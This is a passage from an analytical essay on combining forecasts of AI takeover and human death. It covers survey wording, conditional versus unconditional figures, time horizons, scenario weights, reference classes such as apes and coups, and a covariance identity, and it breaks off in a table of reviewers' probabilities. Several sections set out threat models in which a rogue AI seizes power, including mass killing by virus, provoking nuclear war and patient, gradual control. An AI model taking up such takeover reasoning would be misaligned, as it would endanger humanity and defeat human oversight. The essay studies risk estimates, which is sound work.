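The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three meanings of "disempowerment". In domination, AIs hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build a good life, including to get food and shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The likely death tolls differ greatly. Incapacitation could starve billions, while a disenfranchised population might be comfortable and well fed. Bales does link disenfranchisement to extinction, because people who want humanity to continue currently make many decisions, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard. Extinction would also bring disenfranchisement, since an extinct species has no influence over anything.

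Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, follows Bales in arguing that many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe. He adds that a leading mathematical result about power-seeking AI uses none of the three meanings. In that result, power means the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an AI could seek in order to benefit humanity. A probability that AIs will seek power in that sense is even less like a takeover forecast.

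Combining extinction and disempowerment in one question causes a separate problem for anyone who then multiplies by a chance of extinction. The survey's event splits into two parts that don't overlap:

P(extinction or disempowerment) = P(extinction) + P(disempowerment without extinction)

A hypothetical respondent's 25% might consist of 8 percentage points for extinction and 17 for disempowerment that leaves survivors. Multiplying that 25% by Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover gives 6.25%, but the respondent's own figure for extinction is 8%. If the split were 20 and 5, the result would still be 6.25%, less than a third of the respondent's figure. If it were 2 and 23, the result would be about three times the respondent's figure. The 25% already includes the extinction cases, and everyone dies in all of them, so no further multiplication can recover their share, and the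 only remedy is to ask the respondent for the split.

Once we know how much of a forecast is extinction, Greenblatt's guess that about 35% of people die in takeovers without extinction can help estimate deaths in the rest. If the invented respondent's other 17 points are all takeovers in Greenblatt's sense, expected deaths would be 0.08 + 0.17 × 0.35, or about 14% of people.

People's answers can also change with a question's wording in ways that the definitions don't justify. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. It asked others about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems, and their median answer was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen,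 so it can't be more likely. Dividing 10% by 5% to estimate r would give 2, which is impossible because r is a share and can't be larger than 1.

Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and part of the gap could be chance. But naming a specific cause may also make a bad outcome easier to imagine, much as in the conjunction fallacy. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cautions that survey results from just a few years ago, like these, may no longer be valid because AI and opinions about it have changed so fast. The wording effect still matters to anyone correcting a forecast for its definition, since the correction assumes that a forecaster would give a lower number for a narrower event.

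### Carlsmith's 95% is not a death rate

Carlsmith assigns 95% to the last premise in his chain, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The premise is easy to mistake for a conditional fatality estimate because a reader might expect one at that point in the chain. Multiplying Shlegeris's 35% by this 95% gives 33%, nearly double the 17.5% obtained with Greenblatt's figure, and the whole difference comes from that mistake.

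Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe by humanity's lost potential, so everybody alive could survive one. Humans might live on indefinitely as a protected minority while AIs turn the rest of the universe to worthless ends, and Carlsmith would presumably call that a catastrophe even though nobody died. Everyone could also die without an existential catastrophe in his sense. He leaves a 5% chance that AIs disempowering humanity would not be an existential catastrophe, because the AIs might have good objectives after all, or might themselves be conscious and enjoy their lives. Either could be true even if the AIs had killed everyone. Carlsmith loosely follows the philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition allows new kinds of moral agents to count as part of humanity.

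Thorstad lists other reasons to deny that a future without humans would be catastrophic. Some philosophers hold that adding happy people to the world does not make it better. Others worry that our descendants would suffer, or think that posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous. Someone persuaded by these arguments could give Carlsmith's last premise a probability near zero and still expect everyone to die.

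A panel of superforecasters who reviewed his argument gave the premise a probability of 40%, much lower than his. It would be just as wrong to infer that they expect 60% of people to survive. Members' first answers, given before the team discussed the question, ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Much of that spread probably comes from disagreement about ethics or about what the words mean, and readers can't derive a casualty estimate from it.

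### APS systems, AGI and transformative AI

Many forecasts start from the arrival of some kind of advanced AI, so replacing one definition with another at this step changes the final product. The same superforecasters put an 80% probability on APS systems becoming possible and affordable by 2070, but 40% on artificial general intelligence (AGI) existing by then. These answers are compatible in principle, because an APS system has to beat the best humans only at some tasks that bring real power, while AGI usually means something closer to human ability in all areas. It is less clear whether the difference in definitions justifies a gap this large.

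The panel also estimated that, if AGI existed by 2070, there was a 6% probability that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it had lost control of AGI. The 40% forecast matches that condition, so the product is 2.4%. A reader who thought of both the 40% and the 80% as forecasts of "advanced AI" and used the 80% would get 4.8%, which is twice as high as it should be, even though all the numbers come from one panel.

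Another forecasting tournament produced an even larger gap. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. They took AGI to require AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The later deadline should have made the second number higher, so the stricter definition probably explains much of the drop.

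AGI doesn't have one agreed meaning either. Field notes that answers in earlier surveys depended on the definition. Field's own definition was AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. In the February 2026 survey of safety leaders, AGI meant AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone used it that way. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2033. One respondent said their dates would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only computer jobs, because robots would take longer.

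There is no fixed way to convert between the terms, because researchers disagree even about the order in which the technologies will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world on an enormous scale. Matthew Barnett expects AGI to come before transformative AI, with APS systems somewhere in between. Anyone who borrows a conditional estimate therefore needs a forecast for the exact technology it assumes. A second forecaster's risk "given AGI" might be low simply because they define AGI as a system about as capable as a mediocre office worker.

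### Conditional figures beside unconditional ones

In 2022 the newsletter Future Matters reported on forecasts from Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records. The group gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. It also gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070. The newsletter concluded that takeover made up roughly two thirds of the risk, since 25/38 is 66%.

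The 38% supposes that AGI arrives, but the 25% also takes into account the chance that sufficiently advanced AI never does. Eli Lifland, who collected the forecasts, pointed out the mistake. The group had given an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100. If a takeover can happen only once such AI exists, dividing by that chance gives the probability of takeover supposing that it does:

P(takeover|transformative AI) = 0.25 / 0.81 = 31%

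31 / 38 = 82%

Future Matters now says roughly four fifths. This is a better answer, although the calculation still mixes terms. The 25% applies only if no catastrophe comes before APS systems, the 81% is about transformative AI, and the 38% is about AGI by 2070. Samotsvety also gave 73% for AGI by 2100, and dividing by that figure instead would make takeover about 90% of the risk. Among the five members who weren't heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined, the corrected share is about 71%. These figures are shares of existential risk only if every takeover is an existential catastrophe, which depends on a premise to which the superforecasters gave a 40% probability.

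Restating an argument can cause the same confusion. Thorstad, who is examining the reasoning and doesn't need the numbers, explicitly restates Carlsmith's conditional premises as unconditional claims. A reader who assigned probabilities to those claims and multiplied them would count the early premises again at every step. For instance, multiplying the six running products in Carlsmith's chain gives about one chance in 38,000, while his own method gives about one in 20.

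Multiplying forecasts from different people can give a result that is too low or too high. Suppose a reader combines Samotsvety's forecasts with Greenblatt's 50% to estimate the chance of deaths from a takeover by 2100. Multiplying the 73% chance of AGI by the 25% chance of takeover and then by 50% gives about 9%, which is too low because the 25% already includes the possibility that AGI never arrives. Starting from the 38% gives 19%, which is too high because the 38% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070 and covers catastrophes other than takeover. The correct product is 0.25 × 0.50 = 12.5%, if Samotsvety and Greenblatt mean the same thing by takeover and no other catastrophe comes first. A 4% chance of an earlier catastrophe, for example, would lower the result to 12%.

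## When the two forecasts cover different periods

The 8.75% is the probability of an AI takeover by about 2036 that leads to human extinction within the following 300 years. It would include a case in which AIs took over in 2035 and the last human died in 2300, but Grilo had asked about extinction within ten years.

The 300-year limit in Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research applies only to extinction, and his 50% has no stated time limit. Extinction cases make up half of that 50%, but he later says that most deaths would come well before full extinction. These statements can both be true if most people die early in the extinction cases too, and a small remnant survives for decades. A typical death would then come much sooner than the last one, so the 17.5% and the 8.75% need different corrections.

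### Counting only the deaths before a deadline

To find the chance of death by year T, take each possible takeover date t. Multiply the chance of a takeover at that date by the chance that death follows in the remaining T − t years, then add up the results:

P(death by T) = Σ P(takeover at t) × P(death within T − t years | takeover at t)

Neither forecaster published these inputs, so this example uses two made-up assumptions. The first is that a takeover is equally likely at any time in the ten years, which gives 3.5 percentage points a year. The second is that the delay between takeover and death is exponential, meaning that the same fraction of the remaining victims die in each year after the takeover.

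Suppose the average delay is 3 years. If the takeover comes two years from now, 93% of its eventual victims die before the ten years are up. If it comes after five years, 81% do, and after nine years only 28%. The average over all the possible dates is 71%. For an average delay of m years, the formula is

share of deaths before the deadline = 1 − (m/T) × (1 − e<sup>−T/m</sup>)

The 17.5% then becomes 12.4%. For extinction, an average delay of 50 years may be closer to what Greenblatt has in mind. Only about 9% of the eventual extinctions would happen within the period, so the 8.75% would fall to 0.8%.

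| Average delay after takeover (illustrative) | Share before the deadline | Expected share of deaths (17.5% uncorrected) | Chance of extinction (8.75% uncorrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 15.8% | 7.9% |
| 3 years | 71% | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| 10 years | 37% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 50 years | 9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Assuming that all takeover dates are equally likely probably overstates the share of deaths before the deadline, since the AIs of 2035 should be more capable of a takeover than next year's. If the chance of a takeover instead starts at zero and rises in a straight line over the ten years, 57% of the deaths fall before the deadline with a 3-year delay, and the 17.5% estimate drops to 10%.

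A single average delay can also hide a mixture of fast and slow causes. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from the takeover itself at 5%, and most of the rest comes from industrial expansion. Suppose 5 of his 25 percentage points are immediate and the other 20 have an average delay of 50 years. The ten-year extinction risk is then 0.35 × (0.05 + 0.20 × 0.094), or about 2.4%, three times the figure in the table. Nearly three quarters of it would come from the fast cases, so a forecast for the next decade depends mostly on how likely a quick extermination is, and Greenblatt's overall 25% is not much help in estimating that.

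Some forecasting questions also require the deaths to happen within a set period. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an AI catastrophe was defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In a 2023 project, the tournament's organisers also asked about the death of more than 60% within five years. An AI takeover that eventually killed everyone, after an average of ten years, would kill only 39% of people in its first five years, the deadliest five-year period, so it would meet the 10% threshold but not the 60% one.

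### One panel, two deadlines

Even forecasts from one group can cover different periods. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave 40% for AGI by 2070 and 6% for a catastrophe by 2200, which multiply to 2.4%. Their overall estimate for Carlsmith's chain of events, all of which must happen by 2070, was 1%.

These answers are compatible. AGI that arrived in 2065 would have 135 years to cause a catastrophe under one question and five years under the other. If the dates were the only difference, the panel would be assigning 1.4 of its 2.4 percentage points to catastrophes after 2070. But Carlsmith's chain also requires power-seeking by APS systems, while the other question is about losing control of AGI. The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

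The 2.4% figure leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070, so it isn't the panel's whole risk by 2200 either. The panel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2100, which is 20 points higher than its chance by 2070. If those 20 points carried the same 6% risk, which is only an assumption, they would add 1.2 points.

A survey after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a cleaner comparison because the same people gave forecasts for two deadlines under the same condition. Assuming AGI by 2070, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The median domain expert gave 6% and 7%. (The question didn't specify AI as the cause.) Using the 2200 figure in place of the 2100 one would triple the superforecasters' estimate but raise the experts' by only a sixth, so no standard conversion between deadlines would work for both groups.

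The panel's 40% chance of AGI by 2070 also dates from 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, a median year of 2047. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047, 23 years earlier than in the panel's forecast. The newer definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so this isn't a straightforward update. Raising the 40% would also be a reason to reconsider the 6%, which is an average over AGI arriving at any time up to 2070, because an earlier arrival leaves more years before 2200 for something to go wrong.

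### Disagreement by 2100 and over a thousand years

How much two people seem to disagree about AI can depend heavily on the period they are asked about. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they differ. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), and the other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who were concerned about the risk. They read background material, argued on a forum and summarised each other's views in one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

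The sceptics and the concerned participants barely converged. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Several of those who had changed their estimates credited events outside the project, such as new political interest in AI regulation. "Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years.

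The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The two groups' medians were:

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
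| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. Going by the last row, the concerned group put the thousand-year risk at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. These estimates are much closer than the two groups' estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100, which differed by a factor of more than 160.

The longer period accounts for only part of this, because the list of outcomes also grew. On the broader list, the groups' estimates for the period before 2100 were already within a factor of five of each other, and extending the period to 3023 brought them within a factor of 1.4. In percentage points, broadening the list widened the gap from 20 to 27, and extending the period cut it to 10. By either measure, the longer period narrowed the gap considerably. The concerned group put most of its risk before 2100, while the sceptics put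 most of theirs after it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptics' median chance of AI outperforming humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. Sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robotics would lag behind, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. One said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The institute says it still wants to explain why the sceptics expect such a long gap between powerful AI and displacement.

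Combining one group's timing with the other group's estimated death toll is risky. A sceptic who estimates deaths after a takeover is probably imagining one several centuries away, in a society that has had a long time to prepare. Multiplying that figure by a concerned forecaster's estimate of the chance of takeover by 2045 would apply it to a much less prepared society.

Participants also disagreed about how long an AI would take to kill people. One sceptic asked "what would be the rush?" for an effectively immortal AI, and suggested that it might sterilise humanity slowly. A moderator answered that killing people quickly could be rational, because the expanding universe puts resources out of reach every year and humans might build a rival. Another sceptic replied that an AI in a hurry for resources should leave Earth quickly, since nearly all of them are elsewhere. That reply doesn't answer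 the moderator's point about rivals, because humans could still build one after the AI left.

### Forecasts without a date

Some well-known forecasts have no deadline. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, includes two versions of its extinction question, one limited to the next 100 years and one with no time limit. The median answer of 5% comes from the version with no limit. The mean answer to that version was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard.

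One respondent might have answered for the next 30 years and another for the whole future. This could make a large difference. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the chance of bad outcomes at 7.6% before 2100 and 30% over a thousand years. A reader who multiplies an undated figure by a conditional one doesn't know what period the product covers, so they can't compare it with a ten-year forecast or correct it for delay.

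A forecast can also set a date for the condition but not for the outcome. Samotsvety's 38% chance of existential catastrophe is conditional on AGI by 2070, but has no date for the catastrophe itself. The group also gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. Multiplying the two gives 12%, but the 38% averages over early and late arrivals, and AGI that came within 20 years might well be more dangerous than AGI in 2065. Even if the 38% were adjusted for this, the product would still have no deadline for the catastrophe.

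Readers sometimes turn a long-run figure into a short-run one by dividing it evenly across the years. The tournament's participants gave separate forecasts for three dates, and their answers show how inaccurate this method can be. The even shares below are calculated from the end of 2022, shortly after forecasting closed.

| Extinction caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
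| Superforecasters' median | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Their 2100 figure divided evenly | 0.04% | 0.14% | 0.38% |
| Domain experts' median | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Their 2100 figure divided evenly | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3% |

Dividing the risk evenly across the years gives a 2030 figure nearly 400 times the superforecasters' own estimate and about 15 times the experts'. The 2050 figure happens to match the experts' almost exactly. Both groups expected little risk until much more capable AI existed, but even division assigns the same risk to every year.

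For people who expect such AI soon, spreading the risk evenly over the years can instead understate the near-term risk. The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, which works out to about 3.4% for the next ten years if divided evenly. But their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, so many of them probably put much more of the risk in the coming decade or two.

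Extending a short forecast is no safer. Shlegeris gave a 35% chance of a takeover within ten years and no figure beyond that. If the yearly risk behind his estimate stayed constant, the chance of a takeover by 2100 would be about 96%. But if ten years passed without a takeover, people might have learned to control their AIs, or they might just not have built the dangerous ones yet, and the yearly risk afterwards would be very different in the two cases.

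## When the two forecasts rest on different scenarios or reference classes

Two forecasters can agree on what counts as a takeover and on when it has to happen, and still picture very different events. One might imagine a war that the AIs narrowly win, and the other a takeover so complete that nobody gets the chance to resist. The earlier example of violent and quiet takeovers is a simple case of this general formula for a conditional fatality estimate:

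P(death|takeover) = Σ P(k|takeover) × P(death|k)

Here k is a kind of takeover, and the sum covers all kinds. Anyone who uses the average also accepts the weights its author gave to each kind.

Suppose again that one kind kills 80% of people and the other 20%, and that a forecaster reports 50% because the two seem equally likely. The deadlier kind is now a contested takeover, in which the AIs are only a little stronger than the people resisting them. The other is an overwhelming takeover, in which resistance is hopeless from the start. Now take someone else who gives takeover a 35% chance, and who agrees about how deadly each kind is. That 35% could be made up in different ways (all the numbers here except the 35% and the 50% are illustrative):

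| How the 35% splits | Deaths in contested takeovers | Deaths in overwhelming takeovers | Correct total | Mixed product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points contested, 10 overwhelming | 20% | 2% | 22% | 17.5% |
| 10 points contested, 25 overwhelming | 8% | 5% | 13% | 17.5% |

The mixed product is 17.5% in both rows because the split doesn't appear in the published 35%. The size of the error is the chance of takeover, times the difference between the two people's weights on contested takeovers, times the difference in death rates:

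0.35 × (25/35 − 1/2) × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points

The error disappears if the two people use the same weights, or if all kinds of takeover are equally deadly. It grows as the death rates of the different kinds move further apart. Linch, commenting on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), found a death rate anywhere near 35% implausible and thought that under 5% or over 95% was more likely, even in very violent takeovers. With death rates of 95% and 5% instead of 80% and 20%, the correct totals become 24% and 11%, but the mixed product is still 17.5%.

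The philosopher William MacAskill gave an estimate in the same discussion that shows how much the weights can matter. If AI disempowers humanity, he thinks there is more than a 50% chance, and maybe 80% or more, that the human species survives past 2100. He also thinks that in most such scenarios people would generally feel fine about what had happened. Suppose that two thirds of his scenarios are like this and never lead to extinction. For the overall chance of extinction to be 20%, it would have to be 60% in the remaining third. Someone whose 35% covers only hostile takeovers should then multiply it by 60%, which gives 21%, whereas MacAskill's average would give 7%. (The two-thirds share is made up, and part of the difference may come from his using a broader definition.)

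### How powerful the AIs are

People often disagree about the weights because they disagree about how far ahead of humans the AIs will be when they act. Greenblatt expects less powerful AIs to be more likely to kill a large share of people. A reader of his Redwood Research notes extended the argument, saying that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to guard against missiles, sabotage or a rival AI. Once it had enough robots to manage without people, releasing a lethal virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. The reader could picture a takeover without mass death only if a single AI improved so quickly that humans no longer posed any threat, and noted that Greenblatt considers such sudden jumps unlikely.

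This matters for a forecast like Shlegeris's, which covers only the next ten years. AIs that take over early have had less time to get far ahead of humans, so more of his 35% may consist of contested takeovers, and his own estimate of deaths could be above 17.5%. But an early takeover doesn't always imply weaker AIs. Some people expect one because they expect AI to improve very fast, and in their scenarios the AIs might be overwhelmingly powerful within a few years. A reader would learn more by asking Shlegeris how large he expects the gap in capability to be.

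Greenblatt also doubts that a weak AI has to fight, since it could gain control slowly and avoid provoking anyone. His example is *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which AIs eventually kill most people. He argued that by then the killing hardly affected their chances of taking over, and that doing it earlier would only have added risk and invited a stronger response. He also asked how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%. On this view, a forecaster needs to include a third kind of takeover, in which the AI starts out weak and is patient.

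A rogue AI is less likely to be patient if there are several of them. Greenblatt accepts that mass killing becomes more probable if there are many rogue AIs in different situations, since only one has to benefit from it. Another reader suggested that an AI might choose a riskier plan, such as provoking a nuclear war, if it feared that a rival would take power first. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than 25% of people, so two people who expect the same war could still disagree about the death toll.

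*John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that AIs would pass quickly through the range in which they could kill about half of humanity but no more. For thousands of years, humans had no way to destroy a city centre quickly. Within a few decades of Hiroshima, they could do it tens of thousands of times over, and Levin sees no clear reason why a superintelligence couldn't reach a similar level of overkill against humanity. That would leave few takeovers in the middle range. But this argument is about what AIs could do, and an AI that powerful would also have the least need to kill anyone to win.

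The weights must also describe takeovers that succeed, which may be quite different from the ones that AIs attempt. Suppose a forecaster is sure that some AIs will try, and thinks there is a 70% chance that they will be slightly ahead of humans and a 30% chance that they will be far ahead. The first kind succeeds 20% of the time and the second 70% of the time. The chance of takeover is then

0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.14 + 0.21 = 0.35

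Contested cases make up 70% of the attempts but only 40% of the takeovers (14 of the 35 points). With death rates of 80% and 20%, expected deaths are 15.4%. Someone who used the 70% as the weight would get 21.7%. (These inputs are made up to produce the familiar 35%.)

An AI's patience also affects both factors. Impatience makes deaths from industrial expansion more likely, but Greenblatt points out in his notes for Redwood Research that most kinds of impatience also make takeover less likely, since the AI would care less about power it could use only later and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. Someone who expects impatient AIs should therefore tend to give a lower chance of takeover and a higher death toll. Multiplying that death toll by a takeover forecast from someone who expects patient AIs would give a result that is too high on either person's assumptions.

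### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Forecasters can rely less on imagined scenarios by starting from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces the method to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Someone forecasting the cost of a railway would find out how far over budget past railways went and place the new project somewhere in that distribution, rather than try to predict its particular problems. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* recommends starting this way because historical cases counteract the biases of storytelling. It uses one class for events that killed a large fraction of humanity and another for the extinction of species.

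Zachary Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), applied the method to superhuman AGI, which he believed nobody had done before. He used six reference classes to estimate two quantities, the chance that AGI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that it ends up controlling. His weighted averages for the first fifty years were:

| Past cases | Human extinction | Control of resources |
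|---|---|---|
| New species much more intelligent than earlier ones | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0.005% | no estimate |
| Governments and corporations | no estimate | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% (chance of transforming the world) |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defects in products such as cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | no estimate |

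Turning past cases into probabilities took a good deal of judgement. No invention has caused human extinction, but that doesn't show that the chance is zero. Freitas-Groff started from a standard statistical assumption under which extinction has a 50% chance before any evidence comes in, and lowered it for each past invention that might have seemed threatening but didn't kill everyone. After n such inventions, the chance for the next one is

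1 / (2 + 2n)

His estimate of 5%, or 1/20, corresponds to nine broad categories of invention. Counting inventions individually instead gives 0.6%. He warns that these results depend heavily on the starting assumption, and he treats them as something like an upper bound.

For the intelligent-species class, he started with the finding that half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out in the millennia after humans arrived. As far as he knows, none of the other great apes has caused an extinction, so he divided the 50% by the eight great ape species to get 6.25%. Dividing by all 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He then gave equal weight to two possibilities for what an AI could do in fifty years. It might work as slowly as a biological species, which wouldn't leave time for extinctions like those that followed humans' arrival, or its much faster computation might fit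 them all in.

Freitas-Groff then averaged across the classes, giving the most weight to intelligent species, the next most to other extinction threats, and much less to the rest. An ordinary weighted average puts extinction by 2070 at about 4%. A geometric average of the odds, which gives very small estimates much more influence, puts it at about 0.03%. His reported range of 0.03% to 4% therefore comes from averaging the same estimates in two ways. For AGI's control of resources, the two averages are about 16% and 26%. Across different ways of interpreting and combining the classes, his results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction, and from 5% to 60% for control.

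He describes the exercise as rough, and at least one input looks wrong. He averages estimates of the share of the economy that AI would control after fifty years and gets 30.5%, but the lowest estimate he lists is 34.3%, and a properly weighted average can't be lower than its lowest value. The 16% may therefore be somewhat too low.

The 16% to 26% is mostly a share of resources, not a probability of takeover. AIs could run a quarter of the economy while people kept control of the AIs. Multiplying 26% by Greenblatt's 50% gives 13%, which is not the probability of any event, even though it looks plausible next to the 17.5% from Shlegeris's forecast. Freitas-Groff notes that his "takeover" is broader than existential risk, because AI control of resources could turn out well for humans.

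### Taking takeover from apes and deaths from coups

The 6.25% for great apes works like a two-stage chain. One of the eight species took over from other animals, and half of the large species died out when it did:

1/8 × 50% = 6.25%

Coups give very different figures. Suppose that half of all coups succeed and that the successful ones kill 1% of the population (both figures are made up), which gives a product of 0.5%. A reader who uses coups for the chance of takeover and extinct megafauna for the deaths gets 25%, while one who uses apes for the chance of takeover and coups for the deaths gets 0.125%. These two mixed products differ by a factor of 200, while the products that each use one class differ by a factor of about 12.

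The mixed products combine features that don't belong together. Humans could drive mammoths to extinction because mammoths couldn't organise a defence and humans didn't need their cooperation. Officers who seize a government face people as clever as themselves, and they need soldiers, officials and taxpayers afterwards, which gives them a good reason to keep the killing down. Multiplying the apes' chance of takeover by the death toll of coups assumes an AI that is as far above people as humans were above mammoths, but needs people as much as coup leaders do. The 25% applies to an AI that has the same chance of seizing power as a group of officers, but has no use for the people it defeats.

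Even the apes' chain needs care when we use it to estimate deaths, because a species that loses 90% of its animals still counts as a survivor. We therefore can't infer from the 50% what fraction of large animals died. Freitas-Groff lists a 69% average decline in wildlife populations since 1970, but he uses it as a measure of how many resources humans have taken, not as a death rate.

One objection was that coup leaders, unlike AIs, need a population to rule. Greenblatt replied that they need very few citizens in countries whose wealth is mostly minerals. He thought coups were still surprisingly bloodless there, and that avoiding bloodshed was often the best strategy for those seizing power. One reader answered that a massacre would bring sanctions and stop the new rulers from selling their minerals, whereas an AI taking over the world wouldn't need to trade with anyone. That reply seems strong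 for the period after an AI has won, but weaker for the period before, when killing people might unite everyone else against the AI. Greenblatt conceded that indiscriminate killing might help an AI in a way it doesn't help human plotters.

Death tolls from conquests vary too much to settle the matter. Many conquerors left most of the population alive to farm and pay taxes. After the Spanish conquest of the Americas, most of the indigenous population died, largely from diseases that the invaders hadn't spread deliberately. Freitas-Groff left coups and conquests out of his reference classes. He considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples, measured in one case by a projection that 90% of minority languages will die out. He decided that much of this disappearance was assimilation and so wasn't comparable to extinction.

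How much weight coups deserve makes a considerable difference to the 17.5%. If a reader who trusts the comparison with coups lowered Greenblatt's 25% for deaths from the takeover itself to 5%, while keeping his other guesses and treating the causes as independent, total expected deaths would fall from 50% to about 37%. A reader who rejected the comparison and raised the 25% to 60% would get about 74%. Multiplied by Shlegeris's 35%, these become 13% and 26%. (The 5% and 60% are illustrative.)

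### Whether any past case fits

Many people would say that none of these classes fits. No one has ever built a superhuman AGI, and the cases that look most similar differ from it in ways that affect the death toll. The success of reference classes in other fields also gives limited support for using them here. Railways and bridges have many close precedents, yet *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls choosing a reference class for them "both art and science" and says it gets harder when a project involves new technology.

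Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis". One person cites mammoths, another cites coups, and they disagree just as they would have without any historical cases. Freitas-Groff finds this objection informative but not very damning. He says some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of their results can still suggest a reasonable range. Comparing several classes also shows which one a high or low estimate depends on. His own results are most worrying for people who put a lot of weight on what humans did to other species. He offers his numbers as a starting point that people should adjust using more specific arguments, and he invites readers to change his weights.

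Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction run from 0.005% to 6.7%, more than a thousandfold difference, so they don't narrow the range much. They seem more useful for finding out why two people disagree. If one forecaster compares AI to the humans who hunted mammoths and another compares it to an asteroid, they can argue about which comparison fits better. Freitas-Groff thinks asteroids and similar threats probably give too low an estimate, because it's hard to kill everyone by accident and easier for something that pursues goals.

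A reader can use several reference classes without mixing them within a single product. A reader who gives equal weight to the ape and coup examples can work out each product first and then average the results, 6.25% and 0.5%, to get about 3.4%. Averaging the takeover chances (31%) and the death rates (25.5%) separately and then multiplying gives 8%. This second method is equivalent to averaging all four combinations of takeover chance and death rate, including the 25% for an AI that is as weak as a group of plotters and as indifferent to people as hunters were to mammoths.

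## Why mixing stages from different people changes the answer

The ape and coup estimates come to 3.4% if the multiplying is done first and 8% if the averaging is. Anyone who has several people's numbers for both factors faces the same choice. If x is each person's chance of a takeover and y is the share of people they expect to die in one, an exact identity links the two answers:

average of (x × y) = (average of x) × (average of y) + covariance

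The covariance is the average of (x − average of x) × (y − average of y). It is positive when people with a high x tend to have a high y, and negative when they tend to have a low y. Apes combine a low chance of takeover with a high death rate, while coups combine a high chance with a low death rate. The covariance is therefore negative, at −4.6 percentage points, which is the whole difference between 3.4% and 8%.

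### Ten people, six stages

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's argument about the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and a public spreadsheet lists the probabilities they gave. Most of the reviewers work on AI risk or in philosophy. Three skipped or merged some of the six premises, which leaves nine complete sets of probabilities, or ten with Carlsmith's own.

| | APS systems possible | Strong incentives | Alignment hard | Over $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
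|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
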